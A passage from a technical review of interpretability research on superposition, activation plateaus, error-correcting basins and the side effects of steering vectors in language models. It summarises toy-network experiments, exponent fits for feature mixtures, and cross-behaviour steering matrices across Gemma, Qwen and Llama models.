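The formula does not include overlap because contributions from independent features add up the same way on average, whether or not their directions are perpendicular. The experiment was therefore unlikely to find an effect of overlap. In real text, some background features occur with the target feature, and their contributions do not average out, however many pairs the experimenter uses. Limiting the largest overlap also barely changes the typical one. In 512 dimensions with at least ten features per dimension, the lowest limit is below the Welch bound, so no set of directions could meet it.

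Even a push along an estimate with a cosine of 0.63 would disturb many background features, whether or not the true directions overlap.

A latent can also have nearly the right direction without tracking the feature. In an informal test on a toy network, a researcher trained SAEs, matched their latents to the true features by cosine, and checked the matches with ablation and steering. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present alone, including one with a cosine of 0.92 with the true direction. In the best SAE, two of 22 never activated in that condition.

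### Differences from large models

Crosstalk between individual features is larger in small networks than in large ones. A typical overlap is 0.20 with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but about 0.015 with 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. An effect that is obvious for one pair of features in a small network could therefore be undetectable for an unrelated pair in a large model.

In these small networks, an activation probability of 0.02 means that only two of the 100 features are active on average. Their interference typically gives an absent feature a reading of about 0.32 of its normal active value, compared with 0.16 in the example with 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions. Interference from one or two features also takes only a few distinct values, whereas interference from 100 features roughly follows a bell curve. A threshold that works well in one case may therefore work poorly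 in the other.

These toy networks and the one-layer transformer have no later layers that could correct an error or make it worse. The transformer also has no normalisation, so pushing along one feature direction does not shrink the other features. Neither can show whether activation plateaus exist or how far crosstalk travels through a deep model.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses toy networks with the same 100 features and 20 dimensions. It points out that researchers can measure superposition exactly only when they know the true features. Knowing a large model's weights is not enough, because two overlapping vectors may not represent two separate features.

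*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes a network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities. Its activations contained a map of the cities, and it was still 93 per cent accurate when the researchers removed everything except the directions for the map coordinates. Neighbouring cities have similar vectors because they have similar coordinates, so pushing the activation towards one city also moves it towards the other. This overlap would remain even if the network had dimensions to spare, because it comes from the cities being close together.

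In a single-layer toy network, the weights and the input determine how much ablating a direction changes each readout. In a deeper model, the measured change can also include the activity of other features that the ablation activated. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study of refusal in a Gemma model in which "backup" features became active when the experimenters suppressed others.

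## Perturbing activations inside language models

Unlike the toy networks, language models have dozens of later layers, which may suppress small errors. An experimenter can test this without knowing any of the model's features by changing an activation at an early layer by varying amounts and measuring how far the activation at a late layer moves. If the later layers suppress small errors, the late activation should barely move when the change is small and then move steeply as the change grows, instead of moving in proportion to it.

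Most of these experiments rotate the activation, which keeps its length the same:

h′ = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · d

Here d is a unit vector perpendicular to h, and θ is the angle of rotation. After normalisation, rotating h by θ gives the same result as adding a perpendicular vector whose norm is tan θ times that of h. This ratio is 0.36 at 20°, 0.84 at 40° and 1 at 45°.

### Activation plateaus

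In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran the smallest GPT-2 model on ten-token passages of web text. They rotated the last token's activation in random directions near the start of the model and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau, so the plateau is specific to activations that real text produces.

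A random rotation causes crosstalk and also shrinks every original feature. A rotation of 40° reduces each one to 77 per cent of its original value. In the earlier example with 100 active features and a threshold of 0.7, about 3 active features fall below the threshold without a rotation, 6 after a rotation of 20° and 34 after one of 40°. The steep rise at the end of a plateau could therefore come mostly from losing features that the text contained, rather than from crosstalk.

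Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations from one prompt's value to another's in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For unrelated prompts, the output formed two plateaus: it stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. Models therefore learn these plateaus. The team saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although a later study, described below, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

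A model could learn plateaus, regions around real activations where its output stays stable, without superposition. In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, a reader argued that any model that behaves correctly must have them, because it must give similar outputs for similar inputs. Heimersheim replied that this explains why stability is useful but not how the model achieves it. He thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires. When he perturbed the twelfth and last layer instead of an early one, the difference between real and random activations disappeared. The plateau must therefore come from the layers in between, not from the final conversion of activations into probabilities.

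### Where plateaus arise

In October 2025, follow-up experiments on GPT-2 Large located the source of the plateaus more precisely. The researchers moved the last token's activation from one prompt's value to another's and recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the jump between them. The number of layers between the change and the measurement mattered most, although early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

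Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block, whose neurons process each token separately. To separate their effects, the researchers fixed the output of one kind of block at its average over the whole path. Fixing the attention blocks changed little, but fixing the feedforward blocks removed the plateaus completely. The threshold theory predicts that suppression happens in the feedforward blocks, because they contain the neurons with thresholds. These neurons also switched on or off at a higher rate near the jump.

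The plateaus were almost identical in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, so normalisation is not necessary for them. However, that version was first trained with LayerNorm and then trained further without it. A model trained from scratch without normalisation might behave differently.

### Sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that rotating an activation towards the activation of another real text changed the output at a smaller angle than rotating it towards a random vector with the same covariance (the same pattern of variation across dimensions). They suggested that moving along the difference between two real activations concentrates the change on perhaps a few hundred features, so some of them cross their thresholds sooner.

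Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured the same gap over 1,000 perturbations of each kind. The last layer's output changed fastest at an average push of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random ones, or 37 and 47 per cent of a typical activation's length. Pushes towards artificial activations built from SAE latents gave a figure close to that for real ones, 39 per cent, but only when the team copied the overlaps between the latents as well as how often each was active. Even these had weaker plateaus around them than real activations did, so a sum of the right number of latents does not reproduce everything that later layers respond to.

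The evidence for sensitive directions soon weakened. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline for choosing comparison directions. Against this baseline, SAE reconstruction errors did not have the unusually large effect on the output that earlier work had suggested. Heimersheim then added a note to the 2024 post that similar baseline effects might explain much of its second result. The plateau result does not depend on this comparison.

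### Comparing two directions with their mixtures

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a test that depends less on the choice of random directions. If error correction protects features, later layers should respond to a push along one feature and suppress a push of the same length spread over several features. It should therefore take a larger push to get a response along a mixture of two feature directions than along either direction alone.

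The main experiments rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest movement that the less responsive direction could produce, so both directions are certain to reach it. This threshold is well up the steep part of the curve of movement against angle, so the results describe moderate perturbations better than very small ones.

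They made the two directions perpendicular to the activation and to each other, and then rotated towards

cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

for mixing angles φ from 0°, which is purely the first direction, to 90°, which is purely the second. To the plateau-breaking angles θ(φ) they fitted the curve

(sin θ(φ) cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ(φ) sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions. Dividing by their sines removes any difference in sensitivity between the two, so the exponent p describes only how mixtures compare with pure directions. At p = 2 the curve is a quarter circle, and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same rescaled size as a pure direction. A larger p makes the curve bulge outwards. As p approaches infinity it becomes a square, which is what two completely independent thresholds would produce.

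For directions representing wealth and gender, p was 2.40, so an even mixture had to be 6 per cent larger than a pure push. Steering with the mixture also worked as expected. After the prompt "The other day I met someone who", pushing towards both poverty and femininity produced a story about a homeless woman.

### Why p = 2 cannot favour every feature

Behind the curve is a simple model of how later layers respond to a push δ:

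response = F(Σᵢ sᵢ|wᵢ·δ|^p)

Here sᵢ is the importance of feature i, and F can be any function of the sum. F can be flat near zero, so a plateau is compatible with any value of p, including 2.

At p = 2 the sum becomes δᵀAδ, where A is an m-by-m matrix, which is the same form as the total squared movement of linear readouts. A has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, however many features contribute to it. If the eigenvalues are all equal, the response is the same in every direction, as it was for a tight frame. If they are unequal, some mixtures of high-importance features get a stronger response than the least important feature. In both cases, the network cannot respond more to every feature direction than to every mixture, and it cannot single out more directions than it has dimensions. This limit does not apply when p is above 2.

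### The measured exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of direction that might be features. The first kind, contrastive directions, are differences in mean activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, for 14 general concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. For the second kind, they took the 33 most active SAE latents from a dictionary for the same layer. The third kind came from MELBO (mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours), which needs no labelled text. It searches for a direction that changes later activations as much as possible, and the directions it finds often work as steering vectors.

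The three controls were directions of greatest variation in ordinary activations (PCA), random vectors, and the averaged differences between random texts described earlier. The last column of the table shows the extra length that an even mixture of two directions needs, calculated from the mean exponent.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
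| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The differences are small but consistent for contrastive directions. Their exponents stayed above 2 in five more models (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B) and when the researchers perturbed or measured at other layers, added vectors instead of rotating, used other texts, or halved or doubled the threshold. The mean exponent was between 2.24 and 2.63 in all these variations. The evidence for an exponent above 2 is weaker for MELBO directions, since their interval almost reaches 2.

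Even when the response is quadratic, a single pair can have an exponent above 2 if the effects of the two directions partly cancel in later layers, or below 2 if they reinforce each other. Reversing one direction would turn one case into the other, so over many pairs with arbitrary signs, about half the exponents should lie on each side of 2. The medians of 2.16 to 2.30 are therefore better evidence than the means. Repeating each sweep with one direction reversed would rule this explanation out.

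The researchers discarded 210 of the 528 contrastive pairs because their directions overlapped by 0.1 or more, and making them perpendicular would have distorted them. Most of these paired two natural languages. The exponents therefore apply to nearly unrelated features, and we can infer little from them about closely related ones, where crosstalk should be largest.

### Rotating away from the features

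If p reflects how well a direction matches a feature, it should fall as the match gets worse. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

They repeated this in a toy network whose features they knew. The network removes noise from its input and has 1,024 neurons and four to sixteen times as many features, two of which are active on each input. Pushes along the true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, which fell towards 2 as the directions turned away from those features. At a cosine of 0.8, the exponents were 2.3 to 2.6, about the same as for contrastive directions in language models. Exponents along the true features of language models could therefore be above 3 if the estimated directions are that inaccurate, but nobody knows how accurate they are.

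The toy network is a check on the method more than a model of a transformer. Its weights are random apart from two tuned constants, and its neurons use the cube of tanh, which strongly suppresses small inputs by design. Its input also has a separate dimension for each feature, so the features share neurons but their directions do not overlap where we apply the push. They probably do overlap there in a language model, which affects how we should interpret p.

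### What the exponent means for crosstalk

Suppose a push of length α is spread evenly over n equally important, perpendicular features. Each receives α/√n, so the sum in the response model is proportional to n(α/√n)^p. A push along a single feature would produce the same sum if its length were

α · n^(1/p − 1/2)

With n = 100, the push keeps all of its effect at p = 2, 0.67 of it at p = 2.42, and 0.32 of it at p = 4. These figures are extrapolated from fits to pairs of directions, because the experiment never mixed more than two.

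Crosstalk is spread much more thinly. In the example with 100,000 random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, a push along one feature moves each of the others by about 1/64 of the push's length. We can add up the other features' contributions to the response model and compare the total with the target feature's contribution.

| Exponent p | Effect kept when spread over 100 features | Share of the sum due to crosstalk |
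|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 96% |
| 2.42 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 2% |

The fitted exponent of 2.42 is lower than the true one because the fit to each pair assumes that all other features contribute almost nothing. There are so many other features here that their combined contribution matters. It is about the same for a mixture as for a pure direction, which makes the two look more alike and pulls the fitted exponent towards 2. With 100,000 equally important features, a true exponent of 2.42 would give a fitted value of only about 2.06. A fitted value of 2.42 would require a true exponent close to 3, at which crosstalk contributes about 40 per cent of the sum, whereas at a true exponent of 2.42 it would contribute most of it.

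The measured exponents fit partial suppression of crosstalk better than no suppression or nearly complete suppression. The amount of crosstalk that remains depends on the number of features, their relative importance and the accuracy of the estimated directions, all of which are unknown. The experiment also measures the total movement of a late activation, which includes the intended effect of the push and its legitimate downstream effects as well as any crosstalk.

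### Does a high exponent identify features?

An exponent above 2 does not by itself show that a network uses superposition. Even without superposition, if a network had three features on three perpendicular axes and each readout had its own threshold, a mixture of two features would need a larger push than either one alone. To show that a model has more feature directions than dimensions, an experimenter would have to test more directions than the model has dimensions. Gemma-2-9B has thousands of dimensions, far more than the 33 contrastive directions tested.

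Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran preliminary searches for directions that maximise the exponent p, but found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

A later result cast some doubt on the "necessary" part. Ferreira da Silva reported that he and Heimersheim applied the method to the J-lens, a technique from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token. In Qwen3.6-27B, 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words failed the test, while contrastive directions in the same model passed. Because the J-lens seems to work well in other respects, he lowered his confidence in both the lens and the exponent as a test.

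The results for SAE latents are also hard to reconcile, since a direction can evidently pass one test for being a feature and fail another. In an earlier informal comparison in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, SAE latents broke the plateau at about the same angle as random directions, while contrastive directions broke it at a much smaller angle. But the latents in the June study had an exponent p of 2.28. These measurements don't contradict each other, because p doesn't measure how sensitive each direction is, and the studies chose their latents differently.

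### Basins and curved surfaces

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two explanations of plateaus that do not involve correcting individual features. The first is that models may have learned to be robust to small changes. They argue that this general robustness would not explain why contrastive directions have higher exponents than the controls. The second is that normal activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may move perturbed activations back towards it. They accept that this explanation is broadly consistent with their results.

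In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (October 2026), Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues moved activations around circles in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how much several layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. Real activations lay in regions that the layers compressed, which the paper calls basins. Between two real activations there was usually a ridge that the layers stretched, so the two moved apart. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance generally shared one basin with no ridge between them. When a real pair was compared with an artificial one, the real pair had the higher ridge 94 to over 99 per cent of the time.

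Many layers also shortened the artificial activations, whereas real ones usually grow from layer to layer. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow at nearly the normal rate. A layer can shorten an activation only if the layer's output points partly against it. Later layers may partly cancel a pushed vector in the same way.

On ordinary text, layers also partly cancel what the preceding layer has just added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found this in five of seven families of open models. The correction affects a small set of directions and is strongest on punctuation and numbers. The paper suggests that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. If so, some of the cancellation after a push may come from a mechanism that selects features, with no special role for interference.

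Basins also seem to affect what the model writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in separate basins. Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin. On web text they had not used for tuning, 6.6 per cent of tokens still came out in another script, compared with 8.2 per cent with the best fixed strength. A fixed strength that overshoots or falls short of the basin would explain this modest improvement.

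A basin could also produce exponents above 2. If its walls are roughly flat and perpendicular to feature directions, a push along one feature reaches a wall sooner than a push along a mixture of features, just as the side of a square is closer to its centre than the corner is. Measuring the exponent therefore cannot distinguish separate thresholds for each feature from basins with walls of this shape.

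The two pictures lead to different predictions about side effects. If each feature has its own threshold, a strong push should turn on the unrelated features whose directions overlap most with it. If the push instead carries the activation into another basin, many features may change together towards values typical of real text in that basin, and their overlaps with the push may matter little. Testing this would require measuring individual features before and after the activation crosses a boundary, but experiments so far have mostly measured the movement of whole activations.

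## Steering experiments: which other behaviours change

Steering experiments test the predictions on a model's output instead of its activations. An early example, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), steered Claude 3 Sonnet along 29 SAE directions related to social bias and politics. Some side effects were larger than the intended effects. Strengthening a latent for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent. A latent for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 22 percentage points, while a latent for immigration itself changed it by only 4 points.

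Anthropic suggested that the concepts might be correlated. Testing this requires the angles between the directions and many more pairs, which later studies provide.

### Shifting the meaning of a word

The clearest support for the linear prediction comes from Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. They changed the embedding matrix, which converts each input token into its first vector. For each of 28 scales of meaning, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, they estimated a direction by averaging the vector differences between ten pairs of antonyms. They shifted the vectors of 301 words along each scale by 35 per cent of the vector's length, then restored the original length. They asked the model whether it associated each word more with "kind" or "cruel", or with the two ends of another scale, and compared the probabilities of the two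 answers. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also moved the model's answers towards "kind".

Across pairs of scales, the off-target effect rose roughly linearly with the cosine between the two directions. In Gemma 3 1B, the effect reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The effects were smaller in Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and the relationship was moderately weaker in Llama and Qwen models.

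This line does not follow from arithmetic alone, because the shifted word and the answer are at different tokens. The experiment tests only whether the effect is proportional to the overlap, not whether the slope is 1. If the most aligned pairs overlap by about 0.3, a slope of 1 would require direct steering to move the same answers by about 33 points. The paper does not make that comparison. The effects could also be smaller in larger models because those models respond less to all steering, as Kozlowski and Boutyline later found in Llama models.

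The higher the correlation between people's ratings on two scales, the higher the cosine between the scales' directions tended to be (r = 0.76). Many pairs in the 12B model overlapped by 0.1 to 0.3, compared with a typical 0.016 for random directions in its 3,840 dimensions. Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which rescales the space so that tokens vary equally in every direction. This reduces overlap between the scales, but it also lowered the average correlation between the model's word vectors and people's ratings by about 20 per cent. The linear rule therefore seems to work for related word meanings, but the experiment gives little evidence about unrelated features.

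### Sixty-seven behaviours

Ong and colleagues tested a much wider range of behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests. For each of 67 behaviours, they wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one encouraging it and one suppressing it, and took the difference in mean activations at one middle layer. They kept a direction only if steering along it moved the behaviour's own score the right way. This left 52 directions in each of two Gemma models and 47 in a Qwen model. They still measured all 67 behaviours as possible side effects.

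The team steered along each direction at five strengths, using 96 prompts and four samples per prompt at each strength. The prompts covered six situations, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a model can't show a change in refusal when there is nothing to refuse. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each text on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each prompt and behaviour, the team fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied by the range of strengths, from most negative to most positive, to get one entry in their cross-effect matrix. The full matrix took about 128,000 texts per model.

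| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest push, by behaviour (relative norm) | 0.8–6% | 2–10% | 30–80% |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median significant change (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Typical smallest detectable change (points) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Rank correlation between two halves of the prompts | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

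The side effects were reproducible, as the last row indicates. A second judge from another model family re-scored a subset of the texts, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. The judge's agreement with human ratings was less certain. One author rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the ratings met the study's standard for agreement on only four behaviours.

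Relative to the activation's length, the pushes were about ten times longer in Qwen than in the Gemma models, yet the side effects were similar in size. This is partly because the team used the widest range of strengths that did not degrade the text. A few very large components may also account for much of an activation's length in the Gemma models, in which case the pushes were larger relative to the other components.

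### How much cosine explains

If side effects came from overlap between tied readouts, the cosine between two steering vectors should predict them. Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to all pairs that did not involve a given behaviour, then used it to predict the side effects for the pairs that did. They also tried several variants of cosine, some with whitening and some with the steering vectors' main shared component removed.

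| Variance explained in held-out pairs | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 6.1% | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Raw cosine, shared component removed | 5.6% | 23.1% | 2.9% |
| Best variant | 21.5% | 23.2% | 19.4% |
| Best variant, shared component removed | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

Whitened cosine predicted the side effects best in the Gemma models, while raw cosine did best in Qwen. Removing the shared component helped raw cosine in one model and nearly eliminated its predictive power in another. An experimenter therefore couldn't tell which version of cosine would work without first measuring the side effects.

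Measurement noise is too small to explain such low figures, but two other problems could hide part of a real relationship. First, behaviours differ in how easily they change. In these experiments, the identity of the affected behaviour alone explained 34 to 49 per cent of the variance in the size of side effects. If sensitivities vary with a standard deviation equal to their mean, even a perfect relationship between overlap and internal readings would explain only half the variance in scores. Second, the estimated directions contain error. If each estimate has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction that the model reads, the explained variance falls to 64 per cent of what it would otherwise be. With both problems present, a perfect relationship would explain only 32 per cent of the variance in scores.

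Overlap could therefore matter more than the raw figures suggest. However, when the paper corrected for sensitivity in its "self-normalised" version, cosine explained none of the held-out variance in any model. This version presumably divides each side effect by a behaviour's effect on itself, but the paper doesn't say which behaviour it uses. Testing the prediction requires using the affected behaviour.

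A cosine near zero did not reliably mean a small side effect either. In a smaller experiment, Ong and colleagues steered each of 26 behaviours at its own best layer and found significant side effects at every level of cosine. They also tested a common safety check that assumes a vector with a low cosine to the refusal direction will not affect refusal. The cosine correlated with the measured effect on refusal at −0.22 to −0.11, and the confidence intervals ruled out even a moderate positive correlation.

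*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that steering several traits at once was more reliable when the vectors were made perpendicular, but the traits still interfered with each other. Warmth and sycophancy interfered partly because of the data. Some texts meant to show only one of the two traits showed both, and there were few examples of warm replies that were not sycophantic.

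### Signs that depend on which behaviour is steered

Checking whether side effects have the same sign in both directions is a cleaner test of tied readouts, because differences in sensitivity affect only their size. If steering towards A raises B, steering towards B should raise A. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

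A stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to be significant together, showed that these reversals are not noise. It confirmed 39 of 39 opposite-signed pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen. No symmetric measure of similarity can predict both signs in such a pair. Untied readouts or side effects unrelated to overlap could produce the opposite signs.

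The other 74 to 82 per cent of pairs had matching signs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Overlap is one possible reason. Another is that many behaviours make answers longer and more detailed, so any two of them would tend to raise each other even if their directions were perpendicular.

### Longer answers and shorter ones

That second explanation fits the matrix well. A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of its variance in all three models. The pattern runs from initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end to brief answers and punchy advertising copy at the other. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers, for instance, lowered its score for giving examples by 0.92 points.

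Random overlaps between dozens of directions should produce many unrelated patterns of side effects. But by a standard measure of how many patterns contribute substantially, the matrices had only about 5, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled versions.

The main pattern does not seem to come from the judge. In texts from unsteered models, the strongest pattern in the same 67 scores explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance. The main pattern also remained after the team adjusted the scores for length, so it does not simply reflect the judge giving longer answers higher scores. Changes in length alone explained 11 to 19 per cent of the matrix.

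Steering could change elaboration in at least two ways. A fuller answer has more room for examples, so some effects may result from the target behaviour. The steering vectors may also contain elaboration directly, because prompts that encourage a behaviour often call for a fuller answer than prompts that suppress it. The cosine results fit this second possibility, since the best variant lost nearly all its predictive power without the vectors' shared component.

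Elaboration explains only part of the side effects. When the team subtracted the main pattern, 43 to 50 per cent of the significant side effects kept more than half their size, and at least 80 per cent kept their sign. In the Gemma models, most of the effect on safety behaviours lay outside the main pattern.

### Predicting side effects with a separate readout

Ong and colleagues also built a forecast that does not assume tied readouts and requires no steering. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary texts per model and recorded the activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five steps later. For each behaviour j, they trained a linear probe rⱼ to predict the judge's score from the later activation. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The predicted effect of steering along vᵢ is then proportional to

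(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

This is the linear prediction from earlier with an untied readout, Wᵀrⱼ, which allows asymmetric side effects. The next table compares several predictors by their average rank correlation with the measured side effects of a held-out steering vector. It covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably.

| Predictor | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
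|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the matrix W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the matrix W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Readout fitted to other vectors' side effects | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The fitted readout uses the activation shift that steering produced, so it is not a forecast. But its high correlations mean that a linear readout of the later layer can account for much of the pattern of side effects if it uses the right direction. Steering vectors don't provide that direction, and probes trained on ordinary text only roughly approximate it.

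For the tenth of cases where the forecast predicted the largest side effects, it got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine got 66 to 75 per cent right on its own top tenth, and the differences from the forecast were within the margin of error. The forecast's advantage in predicting sign is mainly that it also covers behaviours without a usable steering vector. It was less useful for predicting size, because a behaviour's average response to other steering vectors predicted the largest effects better.

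### Random directions

If side effects came from incidental overlap, a random push should disturb unrelated behaviours about as much as a steering vector of the same length. Ong and colleagues report that random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the usual strength, while the median significant side effect of a steering vector was 0.20 to 0.25 points. If random effects grow in proportion to strength, they would be about 0.001 points at the usual strength, at least 200 times smaller than the median for steering vectors.

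That comparison is weaker than it looks. The control covered only six cells and one sampling seed, and the paper does not specify whether 0.007 is an average of signed or absolute changes. It is probably signed, because a single entry in the full matrix has a standard error of roughly 0.045 points, and noise of that size alone would make absolute changes average about 0.036. A signed average could be small even if random directions had large effects, because positive and negative changes cancel.

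The median effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points is biased upwards because it includes only the pairs that passed a significance test, and effects below about 0.10 points rarely passed. Across all pairs, the median is probably about 0.11 points or less.

We can estimate the contribution of incidental overlap without this control. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma-3-4B, even if direct steering moved every behaviour by 2 of the 3 points available, incidental crosstalk would typically be 0.04 points and would exceed the detection limit of 0.10 in about 1 per cent of pairs. In the experiment, 33 per cent of pairs had a significant side effect. Random overlaps could produce that many only if all the directions lay within about 360 dimensions, but then cosine similarity should have predicted the side effects much better than it did.

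Nearly all the side effects Ong and colleagues detected must therefore have other causes, although every pair could still have incidental crosstalk too small to detect.

Other random controls are also too coarse to measure an effect this small. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared a learned vector with 20 random vectors in each of 109 steering settings. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the random ones by 0.1. The random average is also signed, so positive and negative effects can cancel, and it reveals little about the size of individual random effects. More usefully, the learned vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random effects in 105 of the 109 settings.

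*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. With ten random vectors per trait, each trait changed by an average of 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations. Sampling noise from 100 prompts would produce a change of about 0.11 if the two sets of outputs were independent. A tied linear readout predicts no change because the added vectors were perpendicular to the steering vector, so the result is mainly evidence that other effects, such as normalisation, were small.

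Random vectors sometimes have larger effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* tested a single random direction, which had roughly 30 per cent as much effect as the targeted pushes at the two highest strengths. Incidental overlap would typically produce only one or two per cent of the targeted effect, so most of what the random direction did probably has another cause.

### Why word meanings and behaviours give different answers

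Cosine similarity predicted side effects well for word meanings and poorly for behaviours. One reason is that subtracting "cruel" from "kind" isolates a fairly specific difference in meaning, whereas a vector for thoroughness or empathy comes from whole prompts that differ in many ways. Such behaviours are probably not single features. Thoroughness might combine a plan to cover several points, a tendency to add caveats and a delay in ending the answer, each with its own side effects.

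The word experiment also used the same kind of question for all 28 scales, so the scales may have been about equally easy to move. Each point on its plot was an average over many words, which removed much of the variation between individual cases.

The layer could matter too. A word's vector in the embedding matrix has not yet been processed. By the middle of a model, an activation contains information about the whole prompt, and the direction an experimenter estimated for a behaviour may not be the one that later layers use for it.

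The two experiments also differ in how much output they measured. Kozlowski and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, while Ong and colleagues scored texts of up to 4,096 tokens, in which an early change affects everything that follows. For example, if the model starts with a list, the rest of the answer may become more thorough.

Results from *How Far Can You Steer?* suggest that distance is not the main reason. The paper used middle-layer vectors for broad behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, but measured their effects through a choice between two answers at the next token. Across seven behaviours, seven depths and four models, all at a relative norm of 20 per cent, the cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the side effect. Ignoring signs reduced the correlation to 0.04. Cosine therefore gave some information about the direction of a side effect but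 almost none about its size. This is closer to the result for the 67 behaviours than to the one for word meanings, even though the test involved no long text.

In the same experiment, side effects averaged 3.6 percentage points when steering was applied 42 per cent of the way through the model, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. Three of the four models also responded best to direct steering at around that depth, so the choice of layer may change how strongly all behaviours respond, regardless of how much their directions overlap.

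### Unrelated features with large overlaps

None of these experiments selected pairs of features that overlap but have unrelated meanings. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, selected such pairs from the SAE latents of two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They had a language model describe each latent and kept pairs with dissimilar descriptions. They then steered along one latent and measured whether the next-token probabilities moved towards words associated with the other.

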